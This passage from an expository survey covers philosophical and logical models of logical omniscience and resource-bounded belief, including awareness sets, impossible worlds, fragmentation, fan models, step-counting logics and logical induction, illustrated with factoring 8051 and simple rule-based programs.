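This can take an enormous amount of work. Suppose an agent believes that at least one of two houses has both its door and its window open. Even in the weaker logic, it follows that if you pick either the door or the window of each house, at least one of your picks is open. There are four ways to pick, so the agent believes four further statements. With 50 houses there are 2⁵⁰ ways, so the agent believes about 1.1 quadrillion further statements, each with 50 parts. Yet the same agent may fail to work out that the user should take the 8:40. Levesque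 offered his logic partly because it would be easier to compute with, but it limits only the kinds of inference an agent makes, not how many it makes.

In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper extend this objection to every model that replaces classical logic with a weaker one. They imagine a program that reasons only by generating proofs in classical logic, and that falls short of omniscience only because its computing power is limited. Describing this program as omniscient in some other logic misdescribes both its reasoning and its limits.

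### Awareness sets

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, extended Levesque's logic to several agents with beliefs about beliefs, and then proposed a different one. In their second logic, implicit belief works exactly as in Hintikka's model. Each agent also has an awareness set, which is simply a list of sentences, and explicit belief is implicit belief plus awareness:

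An agent explicitly believes φ at a world w if and only if φ is in the agent's awareness set at w and is true at every world the agent cannot rule out at w.

This works well for William III. His awareness set contains "England can avoid a war with France" but nothing that mentions nuclear war. The two statements are true in the same worlds, but he explicitly believes only the one that doesn't mention nuclear war. *Awareness* (Schipper 2014) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, and a seventeenth-century king has no conception of nuclear war.

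Pomerance's trouble was different, because he understood every word of "83 divides 8051". If awareness means having the concepts, the sentence belongs in his awareness set, and the model implies that he believed it before he started working on the problem. The observer could use "awareness" more loosely and leave the sentence out because Pomerance hadn't worked it out yet, but then the model gives the right answer only because the observer already knew it.

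Kubyshkina and Petrolo use a stricter version of the first reading. In their models every sentence has a topic, which combines the topics of its parts, and an agent grasps a sentence only if it grasps the whole topic. An observer therefore can't adjust the list sentence by sentence. But an agent that grasps the parts of a sentence also grasps everything built from those parts, so in these models no agent is ignorant of a tautology about topics it grasps, no matter how long the tautology is.

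If the observer puts no conditions on the awareness set, the model predicts nothing. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, review a theorem that for any finite list of sentences, there is an awareness model in which the agent explicitly believes exactly those sentences. In this model, the agent rules out every world, so it implicitly believes everything, and its awareness set is the list. So no law of belief holds in all awareness models. For example, an agent may believe that it is cold and raining without believing that it is raining.

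An observer who wants predictions has to add conditions, and even a mild one has large effects. Suppose that anyone who is aware of a sentence is also aware of its parts. If an agent explicitly believes p and "if p then q", then q is true in all its remaining worlds. The agent is also aware of q, because q is part of the second belief. So it explicitly believes q, and axiom K holds again. If this agent explicitly believes a thousand conditionals, each with the previous one's conclusion as its premise, it believes the final conclusion as soon as it believes the first premise.

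Awareness sets can represent a contestant who reached no conclusion about whether 8051 is prime, but they have trouble with one who wrongly concluded that it is. They can take beliefs away from an omniscient agent but can't add any. The claim that 8051 is prime is false in every possible world, so it could be among the contestant's implicit beliefs only if he had ruled out every world, as in the proof of the theorem.

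### Konolige's incomplete rules

Kurt Konolige modelled an agent's reasoning directly instead of using possible worlds. In his *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, a revised version of a 1984 Stanford thesis, an agent's belief system consists of a base set of sentences, Δ, and a set of deduction rules, ρ. Each rule has a fixed, finite number of premises and a conclusion that a computer could work out from them. The agent believes φ if and only if φ can be proved from Δ using only the rules in ρ.

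Such an agent avoids omniscience when its rules are incomplete, meaning that some valid conclusions can't be derived from them. Suppose its only rule is modus ponens, which derives q from p and "if p then q". The agent believes "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "the streets are not wet". It will never conclude that it didn't rain, because that inference needs a different rule. An observer who knows the rules can therefore make definite predictions about what the agent will and won't infer, which a bare awareness set doesn't allow. The model can also represent an agent that draws false conclusions, since its definition doesn't require the rules to be valid.

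Wooldridge explains that this model appealed to researchers building systems of several interacting agents because the AI programs of the time generally stored their beliefs as sentences, so researchers could read the base set directly. He says the model's main weakness is that reasoning with incomplete rules is still generally too powerful for an agent with limited resources. The agent believes everything its rules could ever produce, no matter how many times it would have to apply them.

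This is a serious problem in arithmetic. One step of long division has a few premises and an easily computed result, so it qualifies as a rule. An agent with this rule, and a few others for keeping track of its work, can factor any number by trying divisors in turn. In the model it therefore already believes the factors of 8051 and those of the 129-digit RSA number. The observer could remove the rule, but then the agent couldn't divide 10 by 5, and no choice of rules gives an agent that can do easy divisions but not long ones.

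Duc adds that classifying agents by their rules produces categories that no real agent belongs to. He doubts that anybody always thinks in one pattern. An agent may fit one set of rules in the morning, another in the afternoon, and none at some moments.

### Impossible worlds

Hintikka returned to the problem in 1975 and suggested that some of the worlds an agent can't rule out merely look possible. Veikko Rantala worked out a version of this idea in 1982. An impossible world is a point in the model at which the laws of logic may fail. The rule for belief stays the same, but the worlds the agent can't rule out may include impossible ones. In the version that Halpern and Pucella use, each impossible world has a list of sentences, and a sentence is true there if and only if it is on the list. The list may contain both a sentence and its negation, or "p and q" without p.

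With impossible worlds, the model can describe Pomerance when his time ran out. 83 divides 8051 in only some of his remaining worlds, so he is undecided. For the contestant who got it wrong, 8051 is prime in every remaining world. These worlds must all be impossible, since 8051 isn't prime in any possible world. With impossible worlds, the model can also represent learning by calculation, because a successful division rules out the impossible worlds in which it has a different result.

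The model then no longer constrains what an agent can believe. The theorem about finite lists holds here as well, with an even shorter proof, since the agent can be given a single impossible world whose list is whatever the agent believes. Bjerring and Skipper, following Francesco Berto, call this permissive version the American stance. If, for any two sentences p and q, some impossible world makes p true and q not true, then agents needn't believe any of the consequences of their beliefs. The Australasian stance requires impossible worlds to obey some weaker logic, as Levesque's situations do. An agent who considers only such worlds believes everything that follows from its beliefs in that weaker logic.

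Awareness sets and impossible worlds give different results when an observer wants to represent degrees of belief. A contestant with two minutes left might put the chance that 8051 is prime at one in three and bet accordingly. Halpern and Pucella extend both approaches by assigning probabilities to the worlds that the agent considers possible. Whatever is in the awareness set, an awareness model gives logically equivalent sentences the same probability and gives the false sentence "8051 is prime" probability zero. In an impossible-worlds model, the contestant can put a third of his probability on worlds in which 8051 is prime. But the only remaining constraint on any single probability is that it lies between 0 and 1. He could give 90% to both "8051 is prime" and "8051 is not prime", so the model would not help an observer predict his bets.

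In *Logical omniscience*, a 2026 blog post, Schwarz writes that impossible worlds also misdescribe the mistake. He imagines making a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. If his error was to take seriously an impossible situation in which the move was safe, it is unclear what that situation was like. Perhaps the opponent's bishop couldn't reach the crucial square in that situation, but he knew that it could. Perhaps the bishop's arrival was no threat, but he would have recognised the threat if someone had pointed to it. He had all the information but failed to put it together, so he sees the problem as one of access rather than ignorance.

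A defender of impossible worlds could reply that such a world is only a list of sentences and needn't be a situation anyone could picture. That seems fair, but a list containing "this move is safe" only records that the agent thought the move was safe. It doesn't help an observer work out which other dangers the agent would miss.

### Fragmented belief

The third logic in Fagin and Halpern's paper treats an agent as a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs, and the clusters can contradict each other. This is one way to describe the person in Parikh's example who contradicts himself about whether all men are equal. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed similar ideas in the early 1980s, and philosophers now call the approach fragmentation.

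*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) uses a crossword to show how someone can have information for one task but not for another. Two people are looking for an English word with four blanks followed by M and T. One fills in D, R, E, A, and the other is stumped. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, and the second person would say yes if you asked him whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in MT. He has the information when he writes an essay or answers that question, but not when he has to fill in the blanks.

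Elga and Rayo represent such a person with an access table. Each row lists a type of situation in which he might have to choose, and the information he can use in it. The second puzzler has one row for working on the puzzle when "dreamt" has come to his attention, which gives the correct spelling high probability, and another for when it hasn't, which gives that spelling low probability. The rule is that he does whatever has the highest expected utility according to the row that applies at the time. A perfectly coherent agent is the special case in which the table has a single row.

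Their theory is meant to give sensible advice to people with limited time. Professor Moriarty has set Dr Watson a hard logic problem and will explode a bomb unless Watson has the answer by noon. With seconds to go, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Obviously he may look at it, but standard decision theory, as people usually apply it, gives every logical truth a probability of 1, including the solution to the problem. Under that assumption, Watson is already certain of the answer, so reading the note would be a waste of effort.

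Fragmentation blocks inferences that would combine information from different rows. If a man has access to p only in one kind of situation and to "if p then q" only in another, he may never act on q. Unlike an agent with an arbitrary awareness set, though, he acts sensibly on the information he has, because each row is a coherent picture of the world.

For the same reason, the agent is logically omniscient in every row. Each row assigns probabilities to sets of possible worlds, and 83 divides 8051 in every possible world, so Pomerance would be certain of it in every row. Defenders of fragmentation usually reply that ignorance of mathematics is really ignorance about words. Schwarz accepts this for some cases. For example, someone who doesn't know what "dodecahedron" means may say that he doesn't know whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces, but the fact he doesn't know is about English.

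But he argues that the harder cases are different. He once explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3. She already knew every step and the meanings of the words, yet she learned something. He finds fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds in such cases, because the pieces of her knowledge could have been in different fragments. He thinks it is still too crude, because people can typically combine two or three relevant facts but fail with seven or eight. He knows of no fragmentation model that explains this.

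The observer also has to choose which rows to put in the table. Elga and Rayo want rows fine enough to capture what the agent is disposed to do and coarse enough to describe it systematically, and they acknowledge the worry that very fine rows would turn the table into an unsystematic list. An observer who adds the row "working on the puzzle, 'dreamt' not salient" after watching the puzzler fail has explained very little. To predict the failure, the observer would need to know in advance what brings the word to mind.

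### Neither omniscient nor ignorant

Weakening the laws of belief instead of deleting them doesn't resolve Duc's dilemma between omniscience and ignorance. However weak the laws are, some agent will sometimes fail to follow them, and weaker laws let an observer conclude less from known facts about the agent.

Bjerring and Skipper say that to avoid ignorance, an agent must be logically competent, meaning that it doesn't miss the trivial consequences of its beliefs. Suppose you see heavy snow outside and believe that if it is snowing heavily, you should wear a winter jacket. Anyone who knew this, and knew that you didn't want to fall ill, would expect you to put on the jacket. The prediction depends on your drawing one very easy inference. What counts as easy varies, since a logician sees at a glance things that a first-year student has to work out. Bjerring and Skipper therefore define triviality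 relative to a set of rules and a number n, both of which can be adjusted. A consequence is trivial for an agent if it follows from the agent's beliefs in at most n applications of the rules.

The obvious static model of a competent but limited agent would give it all the trivial consequences of its beliefs and withhold some of the others. Bjerring and Skipper show that no such agent is possible. Take any conclusion that the agent could reach by a proof, however long, in which each step is trivial, and try to make all three of these true:

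1. The agent believes the premises.
2. The agent believes every trivial consequence of what it believes.
3. The agent does not believe the conclusion.

The first line of the proof follows trivially from the premises, so by the second condition the agent believes it. Each later line follows trivially from the premises and the lines before it, so the agent believes those too, including the last line, which is the conclusion. This holds for any n of at least 1. Each step in the divisions that lead to 83 would have been easy for Pomerance, so if he believed every trivial consequence of his beliefs, he knew the factors before he started calculating.

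The same argument applies to degrees of belief. Elga and Rayo suggest that a rational person should never be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, and that the same should hold for every other obvious entailment. But if A obviously entails B, and B obviously entails C, then the person must be at least as confident of B as of A, and of C as of B, and therefore of C as of A. A long enough chain can end in a claim whose connection to A isn't at all obvious, and the person must still be at least as confident of that claim as of A.

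The argument also works in reverse. Suppose an agent believes the premises of such a proof but not the conclusion. The first line it doesn't believe follows trivially from lines it does believe. So anyone who isn't omniscient is, at any given moment, failing to believe something trivial. This is as true of real people as of agents in a model, and it suggests that competence can't consist in already believing all the trivial conclusions.

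Bjerring and Skipper originally defined competence by a different test, whether the agent can immediately answer yes when asked about a trivial consequence. Pomerance would have passed this test for every line of the calculation, provided the questions came in order and he had accepted the earlier answers. Passing requires him to move from one set of beliefs to a slightly larger one. A model of his beliefs at one moment contains only the first set, so Duc, and later Bjerring and Skipper, built logics in which agents reason in steps.

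The difficulty also affects what an observer can safely predict. Wooldridge proposes that an observer who has observed some of an agent's beliefs may attribute a further belief only if the agent holds it in every state it could be in that includes the observed ones. This standard is sensible for guaranteed predictions, but if an agent draws its conclusions one at a time, the observer could predict none of them. Just before each conclusion, the agent is in a state where it has the premises but not yet the conclusion.

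The deduction model, though static, is accurate for some programs. If a booking program has forty rules and a few hundred facts, and applies the rules until they produce nothing new before it does anything else, then it believes everything its rules can produce. Deriving all of it may take only a fraction of a second. The collapse argument is not a problem here, because the agent has actually gone through the steps.

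Elga and Rayo's more general reply is to make competence a feature of the whole access table, so no single row has to respect all the obvious entailments. When the agent turns its attention to a question, a different row comes to apply, where the obvious answer is available. For example, the thought that you should wear a jacket may be inaccessible while you are on the phone but become accessible once you wonder what to put on. The agent still has to work through a long proof step by step, because its lines become available in different rows.

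The table is static, since it describes what the agent is disposed to do at one time, so it is an answer to the claim that no static model can represent a competent but limited agent. But to predict whether Pomerance will find 83 within five minutes, an observer also has to know which rows he will pass through and how long he will spend in each. Elga and Rayo apply expected utility to the choice of what to attend to next, which gives the observer a starting point. They also grant that constraints on how an agent's beliefs change over time are a serious alternative, and that someone could adapt their proposal to supply those constraints.

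A defender can also weaken the second of the three conditions. Cherniak required only some of the appropriate inferences, but the argument needs all of them, so it fails if an agent believes only most of the trivial consequences of its beliefs. Suppose an agent that believes one line of a proof has a 99% chance of believing the next. It then has about a 90% chance of believing a conclusion ten lines away, and less than a 1% chance of believing one five hundred lines away. These are reasonable predictions about a limited reasoner, but the observer has to know how many steps away each conclusion is to make them.

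## Logics that count the steps of reasoning

Duc escaped the dilemma between logical omniscience and logical ignorance by changing what axiom K claims. In the standard version, an agent that knows A and "if A then B" also knows B. In Duc's version, it knows B only after it has performed the inference. He first gave each rule of reasoning its own operator. Write KA for "the agent knows A" and ⟨MP⟩φ for "φ holds after some use of modus ponens". The axiom becomes

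KA ∧ K(A → B) → ⟨MP⟩KB

On this approach, using a rule is a mental action, and an agent may have to perform several in the right order. To get from "A, and if A then B" to "A and B", it has to split the first sentence in two, apply modus ponens, and join A to B. It must also remember A while it works, so Duc adds an axiom that agents don't forget what they know while reasoning. He exempts sentences about what the agent doesn't know. Pomerance may have known at the start that he didn't know the factors of 8051, but that would have stopped being true once he found them.

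Naming every action made the logic unwieldy, and an observer usually cares only about the result. Duc's final system therefore has a single operator, ⟨F⟩, which means "after some course of thought" and covers any finite number of steps, one or more. Under the revised rule of necessitation, if A is a theorem of classical logic, the agent will know A after some course of thought. At any moment the agent may know very little, and it may know "A and B" without knowing A. But by thinking, it can reach any logical consequence of what it knows.

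The drawback of ⟨F⟩ is that it doesn't specify how many steps the reasoning takes. After some course of thought, Pomerance would have known the factors of 8051, and an eavesdropper would know the factors of the 129-digit RSA number. To predict what either of them will write down within five minutes, an observer needs to know how long the thinking takes.

### Fan models

Jago makes the number of steps part of the definition of belief. His observer begins with a small set of beliefs that the agent gets from observation rather than inference. He borrows the test for these from Quine, who counts a sentence as an observation sentence if any other witness who speaks the language would agree to it on the spot. "It's raining" passes, and Jago also includes "the man in front of me is in pain". A long, complicated sentence that is logically equivalent to "it's raining" doesn't pass, because a witness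 might see the rain and still not agree to it.

The observer then draws a tree of states. Each state has a list of sentences, and the list at the root contains the starting beliefs. Wherever one of the agent's rules of inference applies to sentences on a list, a branch leads to a new state, whose list is the same except for one added conclusion. Write ◇φ for "φ is on the list of some state one step further on", and ◇^δ for δ of these diamonds in a row. Then

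Bel φ = ◇^δ φ

The agent believes φ if and only if φ is on the list of some state δ steps from the root. Here δ is the agent's reasoning depth, the number of inference steps the observer assumes it can take. Jago calls the structure a fan model, because cutting every branch at the same depth leaves a shape like an open fan.

Suppose the booking program uses only modus ponens and starts with four beliefs:

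- p: the 9:15 is full.
- p → q: if the 9:15 is full, the user should take the 8:40.
- p → t: if the 9:15 is full, the 9:45 will be crowded.
- q → r: if the user should take the 8:40, she should leave home by eight.

The agent has just looked up the first, and its programmer supplied the others. At the root it can infer either q or t. If it infers q first, it can then infer t or r. If it infers t first, it can then infer only q.

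| Steps from the root | What the program may have added, in order | On at least one list | On every list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q; or t | q, t | neither |
| 2 | q, t; or q, r; or t, q | q, t, r | q |
| 3 | q, t, r; or q, r, t; or t, q, r | q, t, r | q, t, r |

At δ = 1 the program believes q and believes t, although no single state contains both. It doesn't yet believe r, even though it believes q and "if q then r", so axiom K fails. The program first believes at δ = 2 that the user should leave home by eight. After three steps there is nothing left to infer. Jago makes such states lead to copies of themselves, because otherwise a program with a depth of four would have no beliefs.

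In Jago's method, the observer works out δ from behaviour by finding the smallest set of sentences that would explain what the agent did, given its desires, and then the state nearest the root that contains all of them. The depth of that state is δ. If the program tells its user to leave home by eight, the observer needs r to explain this, and r first appears two steps from the root. So δ is 2, and the observer must also attribute to the program everything else it could infer in two steps, including that the 9:45 will be crowded. The observer therefore expects the program to warn the user if she asks about the 9:45.

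This method finds the smallest depth that explains the behaviour, so it can underestimate an agent that has done only easy tasks. If the program had only recommended the 8:40, the observer would have set δ to 1 and wrongly concluded that the program couldn't work out when the user should leave home.

### Choosing the rules and the topic

The depth of a conclusion depends on which rules the observer puts into the model. If every valid argument counted as a rule, any consequence of finitely many of the starting beliefs would be one step away, and the agent would be omniscient at δ = 1. Jago models an AI system with the system's own rules. For people, he recommends rules typical of human reasoning, which should include generalising from cases and inferring the best explanation. His formal models, however, have only deductive rules.

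The choice of rules can also make some inferences harder than others. Many people find modus tollens, which leads from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p", harder than modus ponens. Jago represents this difference by leaving modus tollens out of the rule set, so the agent needs seven steps to get the same result from the standard rules for "if", "and" and "not". He acknowledges that this does not explain the difference. Leaving out modus ponens instead would give the opposite result, so the evidence about what people find hard has to come from outside the model.

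Jago allows for agents that reason further on some subjects than on others by placing all sentences in a relevance network, in which the distance between two sentences measures how unrelated they are. The observer chooses a maximum distance from the sentences that explained the behaviour, and ignores any branch that adds a sentence further away. Suppose a woman puts on high heels, checks the weather and changes into flats. An observer explaining this can ignore a branch on which she first concludes that murder is wrong and then that she shouldn't wear heels on icy days.

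The restriction stops the observer from attributing to a physicist many ethical conclusions she has never considered. But it requires a network and a maximum distance, and Jago doesn't say how to measure either. It may also exclude too much. Mathematicians have used complex numbers to prove theorems about whole numbers, and a narrow limit on relevance would rule out those proofs and the beliefs that depend on them.

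### Could infer and has inferred

Jago deliberately counts a sentence as believed if the agent could infer it in δ steps, whether or not it has done so. For example, most people believe that there are no dancing elephants in the room, although they have never thought about it, because they would say so at once if asked. The time to reply in a conversation is limited, and Jago thinks that what an agent can say within that time is a good guide to what it believes.

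This works well for elephants but badly for factoring, because the definition requires only that some path lead to the conclusion, and so assumes the agent takes the best path available. Multiplying the two factors of the 129-digit RSA number by the school method takes 64 × 65 = 4,160 products of single digits, plus the additions. If the rules allow an agent to start by multiplying any two numbers, some path of perhaps ten thousand steps leads to the correct factors. A laptop can carry out that many steps in a fraction of a second. An observer who set the laptop's δ at ten thousand would have to say that it believes the correct factorization, which is the same error that made the possible-worlds model useless for codes.

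The proof is short but hard to find. When δ is small, finding a proof is hardly more difficult than carrying it out, because the agent has few paths to choose from. With ten possible inferences at each step, there are 100 paths of two steps, which an agent might well search, but 10²⁰ paths of twenty steps. Even in the booking example, a program that chose at random among its available inferences would derive r in two steps only a quarter of the time.

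Logicians can express the stronger claim with a box instead of a diamond, where □φ means that φ is on the list of every state one step further on. Jago's *Rule-based and Resource-bounded* applies both operators to a program that gives shop discounts. The program starts with the facts that Jones has spent more than $1,000 and that the shop sells an iBook and sunglasses. One rule makes anyone who has spent that much a premium customer, and the other gives premium customers 10% off each product. In its first cycle, the program can infer only that Jones is a premium customer. In its second it infers one of the two discounts, and in its third the other. So it can have inferred the iBook discount after two cycles (◇◇) and must have done so after three (□□□).

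An observer who wants to know what the program has concluded should therefore use boxes. This works for a program that keeps applying its rules until it runs out of conclusions. It doesn't work for an agent that can go on forever adding useless conclusions, such as "p and p" and "p and p and p", because some path can then avoid the interesting conclusion indefinitely. If a program's code fixes the order of its inferences, there is only one path, so the box and the diamond are equivalent.

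The diamond is more reliable for showing what an agent doesn't believe. If no path of δ steps leads to a conclusion, the agent can't have inferred it within δ steps. This fits Jago's principle that observers should never attribute beliefs an agent couldn't assent to.

### Where the limit falls, and mistakes

Any exact value of δ looks arbitrary. It seems odd to say that a person believes q and "if q then r" but not r, and would believe r if we had set δ one higher. Jago compares this to a row of colour patches running from dark red to light orange. The two ends clearly differ, but any sharp boundary between red and orange seems artificial. Belief states one inference apart are so similar that treating them differently seems odd, although a long chain of inferences can connect very different ones. He adds that an observer's purpose in making a prediction may justify a sharp boundary.

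Jago later went further and held that it is never determinate that an agent fails to know a particular trivial consequence of what it knows. Bjerring and Skipper reply with the example of a simple program that believes p₁ and a chain of conditionals starting with "if p₁ then p₂", and that can apply modus ponens only once. Since the program isn't omniscient, it must fail to believe some trivial consequence of its beliefs. The only one is p₂, so it is determinate that the program doesn't believe p₂. This seems right for programs, whose limit may be set by a line of code. The comparison with colours suits people better, since their limits vary with how tired or interested they are.

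Another worry is that fan models include only valid inferences, while many mistakes come from invalid ones. Jago answers that observers should first look for a sensible explanation. Suppose a student hears that he will fail if he doesn't work, works hard, fails anyway, and feels let down. He may have wrongly inferred that he would pass if he worked. But he may instead have believed that hard work usually leads to a pass, and without further evidence Jago would attribute that belief. Jago attributes an invalid inference only when the evidence for it is strong, as he thinks it is for John Locke. Locke wrote that universal agreement on a principle would be a sign that it was innate, and that since no principle has universal agreement, none is innate.

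The structure of the tree doesn't require the rules to be valid, so an observer who knew that an agent regularly made Locke's mistake could add it as a rule. Modeling an agent that corrects a mistake is harder, because the lists in a fan model only grow. In such a model, the slave boy in the *Meno* would still believe all three of his answers at the end.

### Belief and what is within reach

Bjerring and Skipper distinguish what an agent believes now from what it can come to believe by reasoning, which Jago's definition combines. They write Bq for "the agent believes q" and ⟨n⟩Bq for "the agent believes q after some n steps of reasoning". At the start, the booking program believes p and the three conditionals but doesn't believe q. It can come to believe q after one step and r after two, so ⟨1⟩Bq and ⟨2⟩Br are true.

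Their models use impossible worlds. Suppose the program considers two such worlds. Both worlds' lists contain its four starting beliefs, but one also contains "the 8:40 is on time" and the other "the 8:40 is late". Neither list contains q, so the program doesn't believe q. A step of modus ponens takes it to expanded versions of these worlds, with q added to both lists. The program now believes q, because q is true in every world it considers. It still doesn't know whether the 8:40 is on time, because no inference from its beliefs settles that.

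The main result replaces axiom K. If a conclusion follows from some premises in n steps, and the agent believes the premises, then some sequence of n reasoning steps leads it to believe the conclusion. If it still has to work out the premises, the steps that takes are added to n. For example, an agent that can reach p in one step and "if p then q" in two can reach q in four, because inferring q from them takes one more step.

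With this result, Bjerring and Skipper can describe an agent that passes their test of competence without being omniscient. Every trivial consequence of the agent's beliefs follows from them in at most n steps of reasoning, but the agent need not believe any of these consequences until someone asks.

Their logic predicts less about what an agent will infer without prompting. They also define an operator for "after any n steps of reasoning", but an agent can use all n steps to infer things it already believes. So it believes something after any n steps only if it believed it at the start. To predict that you will put on a winter jacket, an observer has to assume that getting ready to go out makes you think about the snow.

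### What each step costs

Counting steps treats every inference as equally hard. Solaki (2022), in *The Effort of Reasoning*, extends earlier work with Sonja Smets by specifying how much of each resource, such as time and memory, an agent uses up when it applies a given rule. The agent has a limited amount of each resource, and can apply a rule only if it has accepted the rule as valid and has enough of every resource left. The approach draws on experiments by several psychologists, who found that people do worse with modus tollens than with modus ponens. Solaki represents this difference by having modus tollens use more resources, rather than by leaving out a rule, as Jago did.

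Her main example is a version of the muddy children puzzle. Two children, a and b, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either knows if she is. Both say no. Child a should now reason that if a were clean, b would have seen this and known at once that b was muddy. Since b said no, a must be muddy.

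In Solaki's model, child a starts with the beliefs that if she is clean, b won't say no, and that b said no. To conclude that she is muddy, she must first derive the contrapositive, "if b said no, I am muddy", which takes 5 units of time and 2 of memory. She must then apply modus ponens, which takes 2 units of each. She has 7 units of memory but only 5 of time, so she runs out of time after the first step and never reaches the conclusion. With 7 units of time, she would have solved the puzzle.

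The experiments support the claim that some inferences are harder than others, but the figures of 5 and 2 are only illustrative. Solaki says that empirical research would have to establish exactly how much effort each inference takes and how much capacity agents have. An observer with those values could use the model to predict where an agent stops as well as how far it can get. The observer could also explain why the order of inferences matters, since an agent that spends its time on a difficult detour may have too little left for an easy and useful step afterwards.

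Solaki, Berto and Smets (2019), in *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking*, add quick judgements that take no effort. They draw on psychology's distinction between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which works step by step and takes effort. Guessing that Paul likes red wine after hearing that he is French uses System 1, and multiplying 19 by 26 uses System 2. Their agent ranks worlds by plausibility and believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones. When it gets new information from a source it mostly trusts, it moves the worlds that fit the information to the top of the ranking without effort, but each deduction takes effort.

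Unlike fan models, plausibility rankings can represent how an agent corrects a mistake. In Solaki's version, if an inference contradicts something on a world's list, the agent discards that world. For example, suppose a student says at once that the ball costs 10 cents. The ball costs 10 cents in all her most plausible worlds, but these worlds are impossible because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. She keeps the wrong answer unless she does the addition, which leads her to discard those worlds and base her beliefs on the next most plausible ones.

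Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini (2016), in *A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents*, divide the agent's mind into working memory, which holds its explicit beliefs, and long-term memory, which holds background knowledge. For example, someone who sees smoke coming from a window retrieves the knowledge that smoke means fire, and infers that the house is on fire. Perceiving and forgetting are separate operations, so their agents, unlike Duc's, can lose beliefs. But they assume that background knowledge is logically omniscient, so an agent that explicitly believes φ can reach any logical consequence of φ in a single inference, by retrieving the conditional that connects them. The theory describes where beliefs come from but doesn't measure how hard they are to reach. In their logic, an agent that perceives one tautology immediately believes every other tautology.

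### Checking a program's limits by computer

If a program's rules and memory are known, a computer can check which conclusions the program can reach. In *Verifying time, memory and communication bounds in systems of reasoning agents*, Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2008) treat reasoning as a series of operations on a small memory. In each step, an agent can read a premise, draw an inference from what is in its memory, copy a sentence from another agent, or do nothing. When its memory is full, a new sentence has to overwrite an old one, which the agent may have to derive again later. They use a model checker, a program that searches through everything the agents could do.

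The paper's main example has four premises: "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B". These can't all be true, and the task is to derive a contradiction using a single rule, resolution. For example, an agent can use resolution to infer B from "A or B" and "not A or B". The table shows some of the shortest solutions when every agent has access to all four premises. The step counts include the empty starting state.

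| Agents | Sentences each can hold | Sentences copied | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | none | 8 |
| Two | 2 and 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Two | 3 and 3 | none | 8 |
| Two | 2 and 1 | 1 in each direction | 9 |

Two agents with little memory can be faster than one with more if they communicate. In the last row, the agent that can hold only one sentence serves as storage for the other. If each agent can hold two sentences but neither can copy, they can't solve the problem, however long they have. An observer who knew these limits could therefore be certain that neither agent had found the contradiction.

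This is a more exact prediction than anyone could make about Pomerance, and it accounts for memory, which Jago's δ does not. But the problem is tiny, and adding a third letter to the premises doubles the number of steps a single agent needs, from 8 to 16. Somebody also has to write down the agent's rules before a computer can check anything. The rules don't have to include resolution, which Alechina and colleagues show how to replace with modus ponens and a rule for joining sentences with "and".

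### Degrees of belief

All these logics treat belief as all or nothing, but a contestant may think it only fairly likely that 8051 is prime. Standard probability theory allows degrees of belief, but it requires certainty about every logical truth. The statistician Leonard Savage (1967) noticed in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* that, to comply with the theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it first, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

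In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, Ian Hacking (1967) proposed replacing logical possibility with personal possibility. A claim is possible for a person if she doesn't know it is false. She has to be certain only of what she knows, and her probability that one or the other of two claims is true has to equal the sum of their probabilities only if she knows that they can't both be true. Hacking pointed out, as Duc did thirty years later, that someone can know p and "if p then q", know how to use modus ponens, and still not know q because she hasn't put them together.

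On Hacking's view, the contestant may treat whether 8051 is prime as an open question until he finds a factor. He still can't give 90% to both "8051 is prime" and "8051 is not prime", as the impossible-worlds model with probabilities allowed, because he knows that they exclude each other. An observer can say something about how the contestant ought to bet, but has to know which divisors he has tried, just as an observer who uses a fan model has to know δ. About one number in nine near 8051 is prime, and the proportion rises to about 42% among those that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide. If the contestant has tried only those three divisors and knows how common primes are, 42% is a sensible estimate.

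In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) asked what it would take to assign good probabilities to mathematical claims before proving or refuting them. They imagine a reasoner that sets a price between $0 and $1 for each claim every day. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so the price acts as a probability. A separate process proves theorems one after another. Traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices, and each trader is a program that must choose its trades in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of days.

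A trader exploits the reasoner if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The trader's wealth is calculated under every assignment of true and false that the theorems proved so far don't rule out. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can be a logical inductor. Each day the algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders and looks for prices at which the collection as a whole can gain almost nothing.

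Several guarantees follow from this condition. The price of every sentence approaches a limit, and these limits obey the laws of probability. The limit is 1 for theorems and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences that the theorems neither prove nor refute. A logical inductor also learns patterns faster than it could prove each instance. If an efficient program can write out an endless series of theorems, one a day, the price of each new theorem on the day it appears approaches 1, even if the proofs are too long to find by then. Where there is no pattern that an efficient trader could use, the prices match the frequencies. If the digits of π are random in this sense, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10% for digits too remote to compute in time.

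These guarantees all concern the long run. On any particular day, the prices may break the laws of probability, and there is no general formula for how long an observer must wait before they are nearly right. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. It could put the chance that 8051 is prime at 90% every day for a million years and still meet the definition. Their algorithm is also far too slow to use. So an observer who knew only that an agent was a logical inductor would know a great deal about its long-run beliefs, but couldn't predict any bet it would make today.

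## When the observer is limited too

Someone who draws a fan model or runs a model checker is not one of the agents and has time to follow every branch. But many observers are agents themselves. McCarthy's trip-planning program had to work out what the airline's reservation computer knew while also planning a trip, with limited time and memory for both.

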